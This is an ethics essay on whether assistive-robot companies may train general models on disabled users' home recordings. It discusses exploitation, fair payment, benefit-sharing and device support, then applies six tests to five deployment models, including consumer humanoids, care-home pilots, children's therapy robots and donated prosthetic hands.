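Suppose a woman lives alone, sees a carer twice a day and may go thirsty without a robot. A provider offers to rent her one for $499 a month, or $449 if she lets it use her recordings for general training, and she takes the discount. If equally useful recordings from paid demonstrators would cost the provider $250 a month, it has bought hers for $50, a fifth of that price.

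In the kind of market Wertheimer describes, several providers would compete for her recordings and she would get close to $250. She gets $50 because no other company makes a robot that suits her, and because the provider knows what the recordings are worth and she does not. The provider has taken unfair advantage of her, even though she agreed and is $50 a month better off.

By this argument, exchanging data for a discount isn't always exploitative. If the provider had taken $250 off the rent, her poverty or disability alone would not have made the deal exploitative. Wertheimer distinguishes taking unfair advantage of someone from taking advantage of an unfairness they have already suffered. In his example, a lawyer who earned $150,000 loses his job unjustly, and a community college hires him to teach for $30,000. The college benefits from the injustice but may be treating him fairly.

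Some philosophers instead hold that people exploit others precisely when an earlier injustice lets them gain more from a deal. On their view, if the state owes this woman a carer at lunchtime and doesn't send one, a provider that uses her thirst to get cheap recordings exploits her partly because of the state's failure. Both views lead to the same conclusion about the $50 discount. They differ mainly on whether a provider that pays a proper price has done enough. It seems fair to say it has, since it can change its prices but not the care system.

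The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Benjamin Ferguson's view that an exploiter must believe, or ought to have believed, that the gains wrong the other person. On this view, a small start-up in its first year might be excused for not knowing what its recordings were worth. A company has no such excuse if it tells investors that its data from real homes is a valuable asset while telling users that sharing it is a small favor.

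### Whether making no offer would be better

Philosophers use the term "non-worseness claim" for the view that dealing with someone can't be worse than not dealing with them if you had a right not to, both of you gain and consent, and nobody else is harmed. Companies have no duty to make feeding robots. On this view, if a company offers one to people who can't lift a glass, on terms that meet these conditions, the company does nothing worse than if it had made lawnmowers instead.

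The American company Discovery Laboratories wanted to test Surfaxin, a treatment for infants with breathing trouble, against a placebo in South America. It meant to sell the drug mainly in rich countries. An effective treatment already existed, but it cost $1,000 or more and the infants would not have received it anyway. As Wertheimer points out, the trial would therefore not have deprived any of them of treatment. *Better to Exploit than to Neglect?*, by the philosopher Erik Malmqvist, discusses the same puzzle, that sponsors needn't bring trials to poor countries at all, yet may not exploit people if they do.

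With assistive robots, the claim's conditions are often not met. The arrangement affects other people, because the cameras also film carers and visitors, who get no discount. The provider also loses its right to withdraw once the user has cancelled her morning carer because she is relying on the robot.

Even where its conditions hold, the non-worseness claim compares an unfair deal only with no deal, and the provider could also offer fair terms. Many duties begin only when someone chooses to get involved. Nobody has to open a restaurant, but a person who does may not serve spoiled food, even to customers who would otherwise have gone without dinner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers on exploitation reject the non-worseness claim. *Exploitation's grounding problem* disagrees with them, arguing that many standard cases of exploitation may not be wrong if the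 consent in them is morally valid. That would help a provider only if the woman's consent is valid, which her dependence on the robot puts in doubt.

The objection works much better as a warning to regulators than as a defense of providers. Wertheimer separates what investigators may do from what review boards should forbid, and compares the second question to setting a minimum wage. If an employer would pay $5 an hour and the law requires $7.50, the law helps workers if the employer is more likely to pay than to stop hiring. Suppose a regulator likewise required the provider to pay $250 for the woman's recordings. The provider will pay if they are worth $300 to it, but if they are worth only $100, it will stop buying them and she will lose $50 a month.

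But she still has the robot, because this provider also rents it without data collection. Where a company offers the robot only with data collection, a badly judged rule could leave her without the water too. Regulating the price is much safer if the company must offer the two separately wherever it can afford to. A public agency could also pay for her to have a carer at lunchtime, which would remove the pressure that let the provider underpay her.

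### Do patients owe their data?

The discussion so far has treated the user's data as something she can sell, but there is also a serious argument that she has a duty to provide it. In *An ethics framework for a learning health care system*, Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013) describe a system in which hospitals continually study their ordinary care and change it in response to the results. They think the usual rules make this too difficult. For example, a program to prevent bloodstream infections in intensive care saved thousands of lives, but concerns about research ethics almost stopped its expansion at a time when about 30,000 Americans a year were dying needlessly of such infections.

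Their framework gives duties to doctors, hospitals, insurers and, unusually, patients, who should contribute to this learning. Everybody has an interest in good, affordable care, and the knowledge it requires can't be produced efficiently without nearly everyone's participation. Today's patients also benefit from information that earlier patients supplied, so they should contribute proportionately in return. Paying the hospital bill doesn't fulfill this duty, because money can't replace information about what happened to patients.

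Patients should normally accept interviews about their care, registries and reviews of de-identified records, provided the data is secure and the work is reasonably likely to improve care. They have no duty to join a trial of an experimental device. The framework also requires hospitals to avoid imposing burdens such as loss of privacy, and sets a presumption against projects whose burdens fall disproportionately on disadvantaged patients.

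Both of the grounds that Faden and colleagues give for the duty to participate depend on benefits coming back to patients. A robot company could still find their argument very convenient, especially because they make participation a condition of being a patient in such a system. That condition sounds like the "social contract" that 1X's chief executive described.

Suppose Marc's dressing robot pulls his sleeve gently because earlier users shared their clips, and every user gets each improvement free. Marc then has a real reason to share his own, at least if the provider crops and protects the video. That reason is much weaker if the improvements go only into a new model he can't afford. The argument doesn't apply if the clips train a hotel robot, because Faden and colleagues define a learning activity as one that aims to improve health care.

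Even if Marc had such a duty, the provider would still have to ask him and accept a refusal, as the National Commission said in reply to McCormick. A provider that appeals to reciprocity should at least be able to show that somebody else's recordings improved Marc's own robot.

### Four standards for giving something back

Ethicists have written for decades about exploitation and benefit-sharing in research in poor countries. Bioethics Today's *For a Few Benefits More* reports general agreement that it is exploitative for poor countries to bear most of the burdens of research while rich ones get most of the benefits, but fundamental disagreement about what justice requires.

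The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a body founded by the World Health Organization and UNESCO, say that research in a poor area must respond to local health needs. Sponsors must also make every effort to get any resulting product to the local community as soon as possible, and sometimes they should add other benefits, such as investment in clinics. Under this standard, a company could test a feeding robot in underfunded care homes only if it had a plan for those homes to afford the finished robot.

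The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a clinical trial begins, for participants to keep getting a treatment that the trial finds beneficial and reasonably safe, if they still need it. An ethics committee must approve any exceptions, and participants must be told about the arrangements when they consent. In a home trial of an assistive robot, sponsors and researchers would have to decide before the trial who will repair the robot after the grant runs out.

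Researchers and ethicists who met in Malawi in 2001 thought a promised product was too narrow a return, since a study may not produce one. Under their fair benefits framework, the host community judges the whole package, which can include health care during the study, jobs, training, and a share of the profits. They also proposed a public record of past agreements, so that communities could see what others had obtained. Critics object that poor communities competing for the same study will accept very little. The public record is still worth copying, because robot users seldom know what anyone else got for their data.

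Under the Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, a company that wants to use genetic resources from a country's plants, animals or microbes must get consent where the country requires it and agree on terms, which may include royalties or joint ownership of patents. The protocol does not cover human material, so it is only an analogy for robot training data. It fits awkwardly because a trained model may draw on data from thousands of households, and nobody can tell which of them earned the royalty.

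Genetic databases have the same difficulty. The Cali Fund opened in 2025 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Nagoya Protocol's parent treaty. It asks large companies that profit from digital sequence data to pay 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue. This doesn't require tracing products to samples, but a serious weakness is that payment is mostly voluntary. Robot companies could still set up a similar fund by contract and use it to supply robots to people who can't afford them.

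Wertheimer asks why anyone beyond the participants should benefit if the participants themselves gain and consent. A film crew that pays its extras doesn't usually owe the rest of the town a benefit too. His doubt is reasonable when only the participants bear a burden, but less persuasive when the burden falls on a group. If a model trained on Marc's clips helped insurers detect multiple sclerosis in strangers, those strangers would be burdened but gain nothing from Marc's fee.

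### The price of ten hours

Published pay rates for recordings of disabled people using robots are hard to find, but one project publishes what it pays for recordings of their speech. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, records people whose speech is affected by conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and stroke. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, a participant gets $180 for 600 samples, and a named caregiver who helps can get up to $90. Lingraphica, which recruits stroke survivors through its page *Share Your Voice with the Speech Accessibility Project*, says the recordings take about seven hours. That works out to about $26 an hour for the participant and up to $13 for the helper.

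1X lists its humanoid NEO at $499 a month to rent or $20,000 to buy. PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) gives $449 a month or $7,999 for Isaac 1, Weave Robotics's household robot. These are current prices for home robots, though neither is specifically an assistive robot. If a user's robot saves ten hours of corrections a month, as in the earlier example, the sums are as follows.

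| Who is paid, at the speech project's rates | Ten hours | Share of NEO's rent | Share of Isaac 1's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | $257 | 52% | 57% |
| A helper who takes over the controls | $129 | 26% | 29% |
| Both | $386 | 77% | 86% |

At these rates, a user's recordings pay for about half the rent of a household robot. They would have to be worth $50 an hour to cover all of NEO's rent. Stretch 4 costs $30,000, and ten hours of recordings a month at the user's rate would take almost ten years to cover that. A company that offers a free robot for this much data is either generous or expects the recordings to earn more than the speech rate, and the user is entitled to ask which.

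Speech is an imperfect comparison. Reading sentences aloud is less intrusive than being filmed at dinner, and the reader can choose when to start. Recordings of spasms or one-handed transfers are also scarce, which should raise their price. But the user would have corrected her robot anyway, so recording takes none of her time, and each extra clip tends to teach a model less than the last. Healthy demonstrators are probably much cheaper for ordinary chores. Koetsier (2026), in *There’s Not Enough Robot Training Data. This Startup Plans To Fix That*, reports that Maxinsights has 5,000 contractors in six countries who wear cameras while they load dishwashers or wash cars. At $26 an hour, its two million hours of footage would have cost over $50 million, and the company has just raised $30 million. The article gives no hourly rate, but Maxinsights must pay less than $26 unless it has a lot of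 other income.

If a provider needs footage of a disabled user because her movements are rare, it can't honestly pay her the rate for footage of someone loading a dishwasher, since the people who earn that rate couldn't supply what she does. It should pay her for that rarity, or hire someone else if her movements aren't rare.

The Speech Accessibility Project doesn't look exploitative. If all of the roughly 2,000 people who had taken part by September 2025 earned the full amount, they received about $360,000 in total, a trivial sum for the project's corporate supporters. But none of them needs the project to eat or drink, and they also get something back. The project reports that Microsoft used the data to improve the accuracy of its speech recognition by 18 to 60 percent. The project's *voice recognition project recruiting adults with cerebral palsy* (2024) reports that its leader, Mark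 Hasegawa-Johnson, wants every speech app to have "heard several hundred people with CP" before its release. Oddly, the project pays participants in gift codes from Amazon, one of its sponsors, which they can't use for expenses such as electricity bills.

### When payment becomes undue inducement

Many research ethicists advise against paying participants more, even though higher pay seems the obvious cure for exploitation. Lamkin and Elliott (2018) describe the dominant view as a preference for low payments, because larger ones might tempt people to risk their health. They observe that this is the opposite of how we usually think about other unpleasant work, where we expect people to be paid more if the job is dangerous.

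Some evidence suggests that the fear of payment blinding people to risk is exaggerated. In two experiments published in 2021, Scott Halpern and colleagues randomly offered people eligible for real clinical trials either nothing or sums of up to $500. In one trial, more people enrolled when the payment was higher, but the researchers found no sign that money made people less sensitive to the trials' risks. The results are reassuring about cash, but they are weak evidence about offering a robot, because the trials were low-risk and few participants are likely to have depended on the researchers for help with eating.

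Before discussing the money, a reviewer should check that the recording would be reasonable for anybody. The same applies to the offer of a free robot.

The payment schedule can also pressure people to keep participating. The speech project pays $60 after each 200 samples, so someone who stops after 250 keeps $60. If a robot provider paid $3,000 at the end of a year, a user who withdrew in November would lose all of it. Monthly payment avoids this. Paying for each correction would be worse still, because it would reward a user for letting the robot make mistakes with a fork near her face.

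Payment raises a different problem for someone like John, who may need a proxy to decide about general training, because the person who consents may also receive the money. The CIOMS guidelines allow guardians to recover their expenses but not to earn anything from their consent. Any fee for his recordings should go to him or pay for his care.

Payment can also reduce a user's government benefits. Supplemental Security Income, the American benefit for disabled and older people with very little money, generally falls by a dollar for every dollar of unearned income above the first $20 a month. If the authorities counted the $257 as unearned income, she might end up only $20 better off. A provider should check how a payment would affect the user's benefits before describing it as fair.

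### A lower rent or a better model

A discount may avoid that problem because the user receives no cash, but it makes withdrawal harder. If the woman pays $242 a month for a robot that normally rents for $499, her rent more than doubles when she stops sharing her recordings. A separate payment is easier to compare with what other users get, though she loses just as much when it stops. The provider could continue the discount or payment for six months after she withdraws, to give her time to find the money.

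Some users may prefer a better robot to $257. ATDev, a Californian company in the RAMMP wheelchair project, plans to use federated learning so that its chairs can learn from one another. Co-founder Owen Kent compares the result to an app store, since a user who teaches the chair a skill could share it with others (Wessling and Demaitre, 2026, *ATDev gives update on its journey building autonomous wheelchairs*). If this works, a woman who teaches her chair to open a heavy fridge door would in return get many skills that other people taught theirs. The company also publishes much of its software openly.

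That comes closer than cash to the reciprocity Faden and colleagues have in mind. But it is still a plan, and ATDev expects to take up to five years to have an approved chair that insurance will pay for. Open software may also help people the contributors would rather not help, such as warehouse operators, who can download it too. A license can reserve the shared skills for assistive use, but that makes them less open. A shared model also counts as repayment only for people it works for, so the provider should test it on users with the same impairments as the contributors before telling the contributors they have been repaid.

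### Second Sight and the duty to keep devices working

For someone who depends on a device, the most important benefit may be that it keeps working. Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, an implant for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images through a small processor to 60 electrodes on the retina, and users learned to interpret the flashes of light they saw. Thirty people tested it in a trial that began in 2007, and the FDA approved it in 2013. More than 350 people worldwide received the company's retinal implants.

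The company abandoned the Argus II in 2019 to focus on a brain implant. In March 2020 it laid off most of its staff and nearly went bankrupt. In 2022, IEEE Spectrum described users who could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts for hardware still in their eyes. One man whose processor broke got his system working again only through contacts among patients and doctors. Another user, Terry Byland, had helped the company test its first implant for years before he received its second. He too had no one to go to for help if something failed.

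This case is relevant because the early users gave the company years of experience it needed with a device nobody had lived with before, and no one had set money aside to support them afterwards. The case was not about selling recordings, and running out of money isn't the same as cheating people. The Declaration of Helsinki's rule on access after a trial would have covered at most the 30 trial participants, because the later patients were customers. A provider that trains on its customers' recordings is treating them partly as research participants, so it should also promise them access afterwards.

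Providers usually promise support through a warranty. NEO's buyers get a three-year warranty, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, but it would be no use to them if the company closed. Moxie's owners lost their robot's voice largely because its maker shut down. The provider needs to pay for continued support before it gets into trouble, by putting money in a trust, storing spare parts with someone else, and arranging for the repair manuals and software to become public if it closes.

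A duty to support every device forever would discourage companies from making devices for small groups of patients. A fixed period is more reasonable, perhaps five years from the last sale, with the repair tools released at the end. A robot provider could also pay for a replacement from another company, an option that people with retinal implants didn't have.

### A seat on the board

*Is Silicon Valley ready to put robots in people's homes?* reports that Keith Platt, an investor in Georgia with quadriplegia who eats with the help of Hello Robot's Stretch, put money into the company after living with the robot and has joined its board. He now has a say in how the company is run. The first time he had the robot serve him a protein shake for breakfast, it took almost two hours, and with practice he got it down to a few minutes. That experience presumably taught him things about the product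 that the other directors don't know.

Platt is an encouraging example but a poor model for other users. His board seat followed an investment, and most people who need a feeding robot have no money to invest. A director also has duties to the company, and a shareholder gains when the company earns more from users' recordings. Users who own no shares therefore need representatives without this conflict, even if Platt himself would not put profit first.

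Disabled people were involved in ATDev from the beginning. Kent, who has used a power wheelchair for over 30 years, told Wessling and Demaitre, "You've got to be in the room." Many of the researchers in the RAMMP project also use wheelchairs. But founders and researchers are not typical users, and their involvement leaves open who makes decisions about the recordings.

Users could elect a committee to review new uses of their data, with the power to block even those the company's lawyers consider legal. An outside disability organization should pay the members for their time, using money the company has committed in advance, so that they don't lose pay for voting against the company. Residents like John would need a representative who doesn't work for the care home. The committee can't raise anyone's fee above what the recordings are worth, but it can make the provider disclose what it earns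 from them, which the woman with the $50 discount could not find out.

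## Five deployment models judged

A users' committee that can block new uses of recordings needs consistent criteria for its decisions. Six tests summarize the provider's obligations, and a committee, a hospital or a charity could apply them before any recording is used for general training.

1. Separability: would the robot still do its job for this user if the provider switched general training off?
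2. Necessity: are these users' recordings needed, or could paid demonstrators, staff, manikins or simulation supply the data?
3. Risk: is the added risk acceptable without counting the benefits of care?
4. Refusal: can the user say no, now or later, and keep the same robot and the same help?
5. Return: do the gains reach users like the people in the recordings?
6. Outside check: does someone the provider can't overrule verify the other answers?

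The tests are applied in order because passing a later one doesn't make up for failing an earlier one. For example, paying a woman well doesn't make it necessary to film her in the bath. Separability comes first because it determines how much the provider may ask of her. If the robot can help her without using her data for training, she must be free to refuse that use. A provider that says it can't fund the robot without the recordings must prove this to an outsider. Even then, it may require sharing only from competent adults who don't have the robot yet.

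A provider can build separability into the machine. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, the company's four-legged robot Spot works without internet access, but owners must periodically connect a tablet that passes diagnostic data to the company. Owners can inspect the performance metrics but not the encrypted service logs.

The verdicts below apply only to general training. A robot that fails most of the tests may still be well worth having with general training switched off.

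### A consumer robot with an opt-out

1X's FAQ for NEO is milder than the "social contract" its chief executive described. According to the FAQ, as quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), owners who don't want to help improve NEO "can always opt out." They can therefore refuse general training and keep the service, so NEO's stated policy passes the refusal test.

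The effect of opting out of training is less clear while NEO still depends on human operators. An owner who opts out but keeps the operators has the same robot as everyone else. If opting out also means losing the operators, the owner has a $20,000 machine that can't do much, which would annoy a non-disabled person but could leave a disabled person without a meal.

Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) lists some good safeguards. Operators can't take control without the owner's approval, 1X can blur people in the operator's view, and owners can mark no-go zones. But the risk test also depends on whether the company blurs the recordings it keeps.

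TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 48 were happy with it, 340 thought it sounded awful, and 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. A reader poll is weak evidence of what buyers think, but this one gives little support for sharing data by default.

1X doesn't need disabled owners' recordings of ordinary chores, because healthy adults can demonstrate them. *Fostering Robots* (Pablo-Martí and Mir Fernández, 2025) suggests that ordinary families could host robots for a limited time, much as volunteers raise guide-dog puppies. The robot would redact recordings itself, and families could inspect and delete them. The proposal is only conceptual, but it is a way to collect data in real homes without recruiting people who depend on the robot.

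Buyers who can do their own housework may reasonably accept NEO's terms. 1X should not train on recordings from owners who rely on the robot unless they opt in. This verdict would change if the contract guaranteed those owners the same help after they refused and an outsider could check that they got it.

### Robots that disabled people control themselves

For *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich tested robotic assistance in the home of a person with limited mobility. They treated the study as a contract of collaboration with the participant, and the university's ethics commission reviewed the proposal. The participant agreed to filming at home, and the researchers confirmed this consent before publishing anything that identified the participant. The robot's data stays private because of the participant's privacy concerns. A study with one volunteer can't show how well this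 approach would work with a thousand customers, but a small company could copy most of it.

Sielo, a Canadian start-up, will soon face these decisions. eWeek's *What an AI Robotic Arm Could Mean for New Zealand's Disability Support* (2026) reports that the company plans to test its robotic arm, Arlo, in homes by the end of the year. Hollis Pierce, its head of accessibility, uses a powered wheelchair and helped test the arm. Sielo wants Arlo to learn and repeat its user's routine movements, which doesn't require general training. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, a Georgia Tech study, uses a learning method chosen partly because it needs few demonstrations to train a robot arm. A user's own recordings could therefore be enough, and they could stay on the robot.

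Some general training is also acceptable for this kind of robot, because models for feeding and dressing need some recordings from disabled people. Those people benefit if the results reach their own robots. Hello Robot could justify a few planned, paid sessions with users who agree to them separately. The training would become unacceptable if the company, or a laboratory that bought a Stretch, gave the recordings to a developer of general household robots without asking the users.

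### Care homes in a state program

China's pilot program brings manufacturers' robots to older people in homes and institutions. The robots' help does not depend on training models for other markets, and staff could supply much of the data. *CRAB-H* describes SONAR, a dataset of 61.7 hours of recordings from motion sensors worn by 14 professional caregivers during 23 nursing-home activities. SONAR could help a robot recognize what care work involves, but it contains no robot movements to imitate.

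Developers can also begin with people who find it easier to refuse. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) first tested a medication robot for people with dementia on 12 healthy adults. It deleted audio after each interaction and removed identifiers from gaze data during collection. Testing with healthy adults first is right, although they can't show how a confused person will react to a prompt. The developers will eventually need to test with people who have dementia, but only to improve robots for them.

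Refusal is the hardest test in a care home. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a caregiver recommended robots that help patients in bed, but said staff would need consent from the patient or, in cases of dementia, a relative. This rule is sensible for the help itself, but a relative's consent is not enough to use a resident's data for general robot training without evidence of the resident's own wishes.

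The program also has no obvious outside reviewer. One of the two ministries behind it is responsible for industry, and both want the pilot to succeed. In New Zealand, by contrast, a university piloted the assistive robot Bomy in retirement homes, and an ethics committee normally reviews university research of that kind.

Manufacturers in the Chinese program should be free to use recordings to find faults and improve care, but not for general training. General training could become acceptable for care robots if a purchasing rule limited it to recordings of staff and residents who had separately agreed to it, and gave an independent body access to the manufacturers' records.

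### Therapy robots for children

Moxie passed the separability test because it didn't need stored transcripts to talk, but it failed the refusal test because a parent who withdrew consent lost the robot. Several participants in the workshops by Axelsson and colleagues worried that children would form inappropriate attachments to robots. Attachment makes the refusal problem worse, because a child who loves a robot is unlikely to ask for less of it, and a parent who withdraws consent may be taking away what the child considers a friend.

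Adults can supply the data for warehouse and household robots, and permanent, identifiable video of a child poses more than minimal risk. A better consent form or fee would not change the verdict for those products. A hospital's ethics board could reasonably approve limited use of movement data, without video, to improve therapy for children with the same condition. Equivalent oversight is harder to find for robots sold to families because, as Axelsson and colleagues point out, commercial auditing exists for AI software but is still limited for robots.

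### Prosthetic hands, sold and donated

The clearest example of general training on disabled people's data involves a prosthetic hand. *PSYONIC partners with ABB Robotics to apply human touch to robot dexterity* (Demaitre, 2026) reports that the two companies are using data from prosthesis wearers to train industrial robots. More than 300 patients use PSYONIC's Ability Hand, which is covered by Medicare, the American public insurer for older and some disabled people. Aadeel Akhtar, PSYONIC's founder, says that teleoperation and video analysis capture only positions, whereas wearers can feel how firmly to hold a mug or a raspberry. The first uses will be picking and placing objects in car plants and warehouses, and handling laboratory glassware.

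According to an article republished by the robotics hub MassRobotics (2026), the system captures a correction every time a wearer steadies a slipping glass. Neither article mentions consent or payment. The data may come from a few well-paid volunteers in planned sessions, which would be fine, or from everyone's daily use, which would be acceptable only if each wearer had agreed. Akhtar adds that sales to robotics companies "can help access to robotic limbs." That may be true of the hardware, but PSYONIC would still have to show that wearers get a cheaper or better hand.

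Someone who receives a hand from a charity has less power to refuse data collection. The Ability Fund, managed by the Range of Motion Project, provides a bionic hand to an uninsured American and a prosthetic leg to a patient in Guatemala or Ecuador for every $25,000 raised. An earlier appeal, Limbs for Life Foundation's *Welcome to Our Bionic Revolution*, names PSYONIC as a partner. Nothing links the fund's recipients to ABB's robots, but the fund should ask PSYONIC about any such link before ordering another hand.

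Esper Bionics had donated more than 80 prosthetic hands to Ukrainian veterans when UNITED24 Media reported on the company. According to Sifted, it sells the hand in Ukraine for $7,000, the cost of production, while American insurers pay $22,000. Newsday reports that Esper's service center in Ukraine saves patients from traveling abroad for repairs or resizing. A wearer who had a dispute with the company over data could lose that service.

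A company may use wearers' data to improve their own prosthetic hands, provided they can refuse without losing repairs. Using data from donated hands for general training is unacceptable unless someone independent asks the wearers for permission after the fitting and the company pays them what it would pay any other wearer. A charity could require both when it buys the hands.

| Test | Consumer home robot | User-controlled disability robot | State-backed care-home pilot | Children's therapy robot | Donated device |
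|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Necessity | Fail for ordinary chores | Pass for assistive tasks | Fail for most tasks | Fail for other products | Fail for factory robots |
| Risk | Unclear | Pass in planned sessions | Fail for residents who can't consent | Fail for stored video | Pass for grip data alone |
| Refusal | Promised but unproven | Pass if consent is separate | Unclear | Fail in Moxie's case | Unclear |
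| Return | Pass for owners | Pass if users get the results | Unclear | Fail for other markets | Fail for factory robots |
| Outside check | None known | Pass in university studies | Weak | Pass only in reviewed research | Possible through the charity |
| General training? | Not on dependent owners | Yes, for assistive models | No | No | No |
| What would change the verdict | Opt-in and guaranteed help | Undisclosed transfer to other developers | Separate consent and independent inspection, for care robots only | Use limited to therapy for the same condition | Independent request and equal pay |

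All five models pass the separability test, so none of these providers can say that its robot needs general training to work. They could still argue that they need the income.

### What strict terms would cost

These tests take time and money, and someone who can't lift a glass needs a robot now. If the tests delayed a feeding robot by six months and a thousand people were waiting for it, they would lose a combined 500 years of help. The legal scholar Omri Ben Shahar criticizes what he calls "data precautionism," which he says leads to heavy regulation regardless of costs and benefits. In *Simulation platform RCareWorld aims to advance research in caregiving robots*, Bhattacharjee lists the price of robots and the need for review-board approval among the barriers to entering his field.

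Ben Shahar's complaint is most persuasive where experience has shown that the benefits easily outweigh the harms. Home robots have no such record yet. Most of the burden also comes from general training, so a company that only wants its robot to bring someone a drink can avoid it.

Consent design is mostly a one-time expense. A provider that spent $60,000 designing and testing the process, plus $50 on an explanatory visit to each home, would pay $650 per user with 100 users and $56 with 10,000. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why small organizations should share their forms and software.

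Minimization saves money on storage and labelling, but cropping and masking take engineering work. A more serious drawback is that the provider misses rare events and may improve its models more slowly, which could delay the next robot but not necessarily the current one.

Paying a hundred users at the Speech Accessibility Project's rate of $257 for ten hours a month would cost $154,200 over six months, roughly a fifth of the CA$1 million that Sielo has raised. A company that small should record a few planned sessions instead.

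The objection is strongest when recordings subsidize the robot. Suppose a robot rents for $499 a month and each user's recordings are worth $250 a month to the provider. If everyone has to share, the provider can charge $249. If half of them refuse and everyone pays the same rent, it has to charge $374, and some people will no longer be able to afford the robot. The provider could instead charge $249 to those who share and $499 to those who don't, but then poorer users couldn't really refuse. Someone has to pay for the freedom to refuse, and a public insurer or charity is better placed to do so than the person who needs the robot. Where nobody will pay, offering the robot on condition that users share their recordings still seems better than offering no robot.

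A small non-profit deserves some flexibility. With eight users it can't plot a learning curve, so it could rely on published results to meet the necessity test. It could return benefits through free repairs instead of cash, and use a university's ethics board for the outside check. But the requirements on separability, risk and refusal should apply in full. Keeping care data apart from training data is easiest at the start, and a leaked picture of a man in the shower humiliates him just as much if a charity took it. A non-profit that sells recordings for general training should meet the same terms as any company.

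### Who could apply the tests

Some developers already run their own ethics reviews. Song and colleagues conducted an internal review for their HABIT dataset and included a data-security reviewer. They offer the review record on request. But the people recorded were all full-time employees of the institution that wanted the data.

Hiring an outside board doesn't guarantee rigor either. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office revealed that it had sent three private review boards a fake study of an invented surgical gel. Two rejected it, but the third approved it. A company can shop around for a lenient board, so a public body should assign the reviewers and collect their fees. Ethics review matters most for children and residents like John, because a board can refuse on their behalf.

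Users could also control the data themselves. In a data trust, trustees have a legal duty to manage data for the people it concerns, while members of a data cooperative own the organization and vote on its rules. The Swiss cooperative MIDATA lets people decide which research projects may use their health data, and several thousand took part in a study of pollen allergies through one of its apps. Their participation shows that people will use such a system for research, but not that a cooperative could bargain with a robot company.

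Patient groups have had more success with bargaining. Sharon and Patrick Terry founded PXE International in 1995, after doctors diagnosed their two children with a rare disease that affects the skin, eyes and arteries. The group collected blood and tissue from patients and set conditions for researchers' use of the samples. Scientists found the gene in 2000, and the group obtained rights in the patent, so it could influence the price of tests. Families affected by Canavan disease, a fatal brain disorder, had given samples to a researcher without such an agreement. The hospital where he worked patented the gene and charged for tests, and the families sued it.

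PXE International succeeded partly because researchers couldn't easily get the samples elsewhere. Users with rare movements have similar leverage if they organize before handing over their recordings. But a trust needs money and staff, and it can't see what a robot records unless the provider's contract lets it inspect.

Funders and insurers can require such a contract before the first recording. Stanford University similarly withheld AI research grants until researchers had discussed their projects' risks to society with a panel. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58 percent of the researchers surveyed said the process had influenced their project's design. These self-reports don't show that the projects did less harm.

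Insurers also need oversight because they want data for themselves. Medicare normally keeps paying for a sleep apnea breathing machine only if records show that the patient uses it for at least four hours on 70 percent of nights in a month. If Medicare demanded similar proof from people with feeding robots, providers would have another reason to record them. Medicare, which covers the Ability Hand, could instead require PSYONIC to let every wearer refuse the use of their data for general training.

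Regulators can act against companies that don't answer to a funder or insurer, and they can impose penalties that a contract can't. The FTC made Ring delete algorithms it had built on customers' videos, but only after employees and contractors had watched the videos. When public money or charity pays for an assistive robot, the buyer is therefore the best first checker, provided the contract also gives an organization of disabled people the right to inspect. A disabled person who buys NEO with her own money has no funder to bargain for her, so she will need a regulator to enforce the promise that she can opt out.
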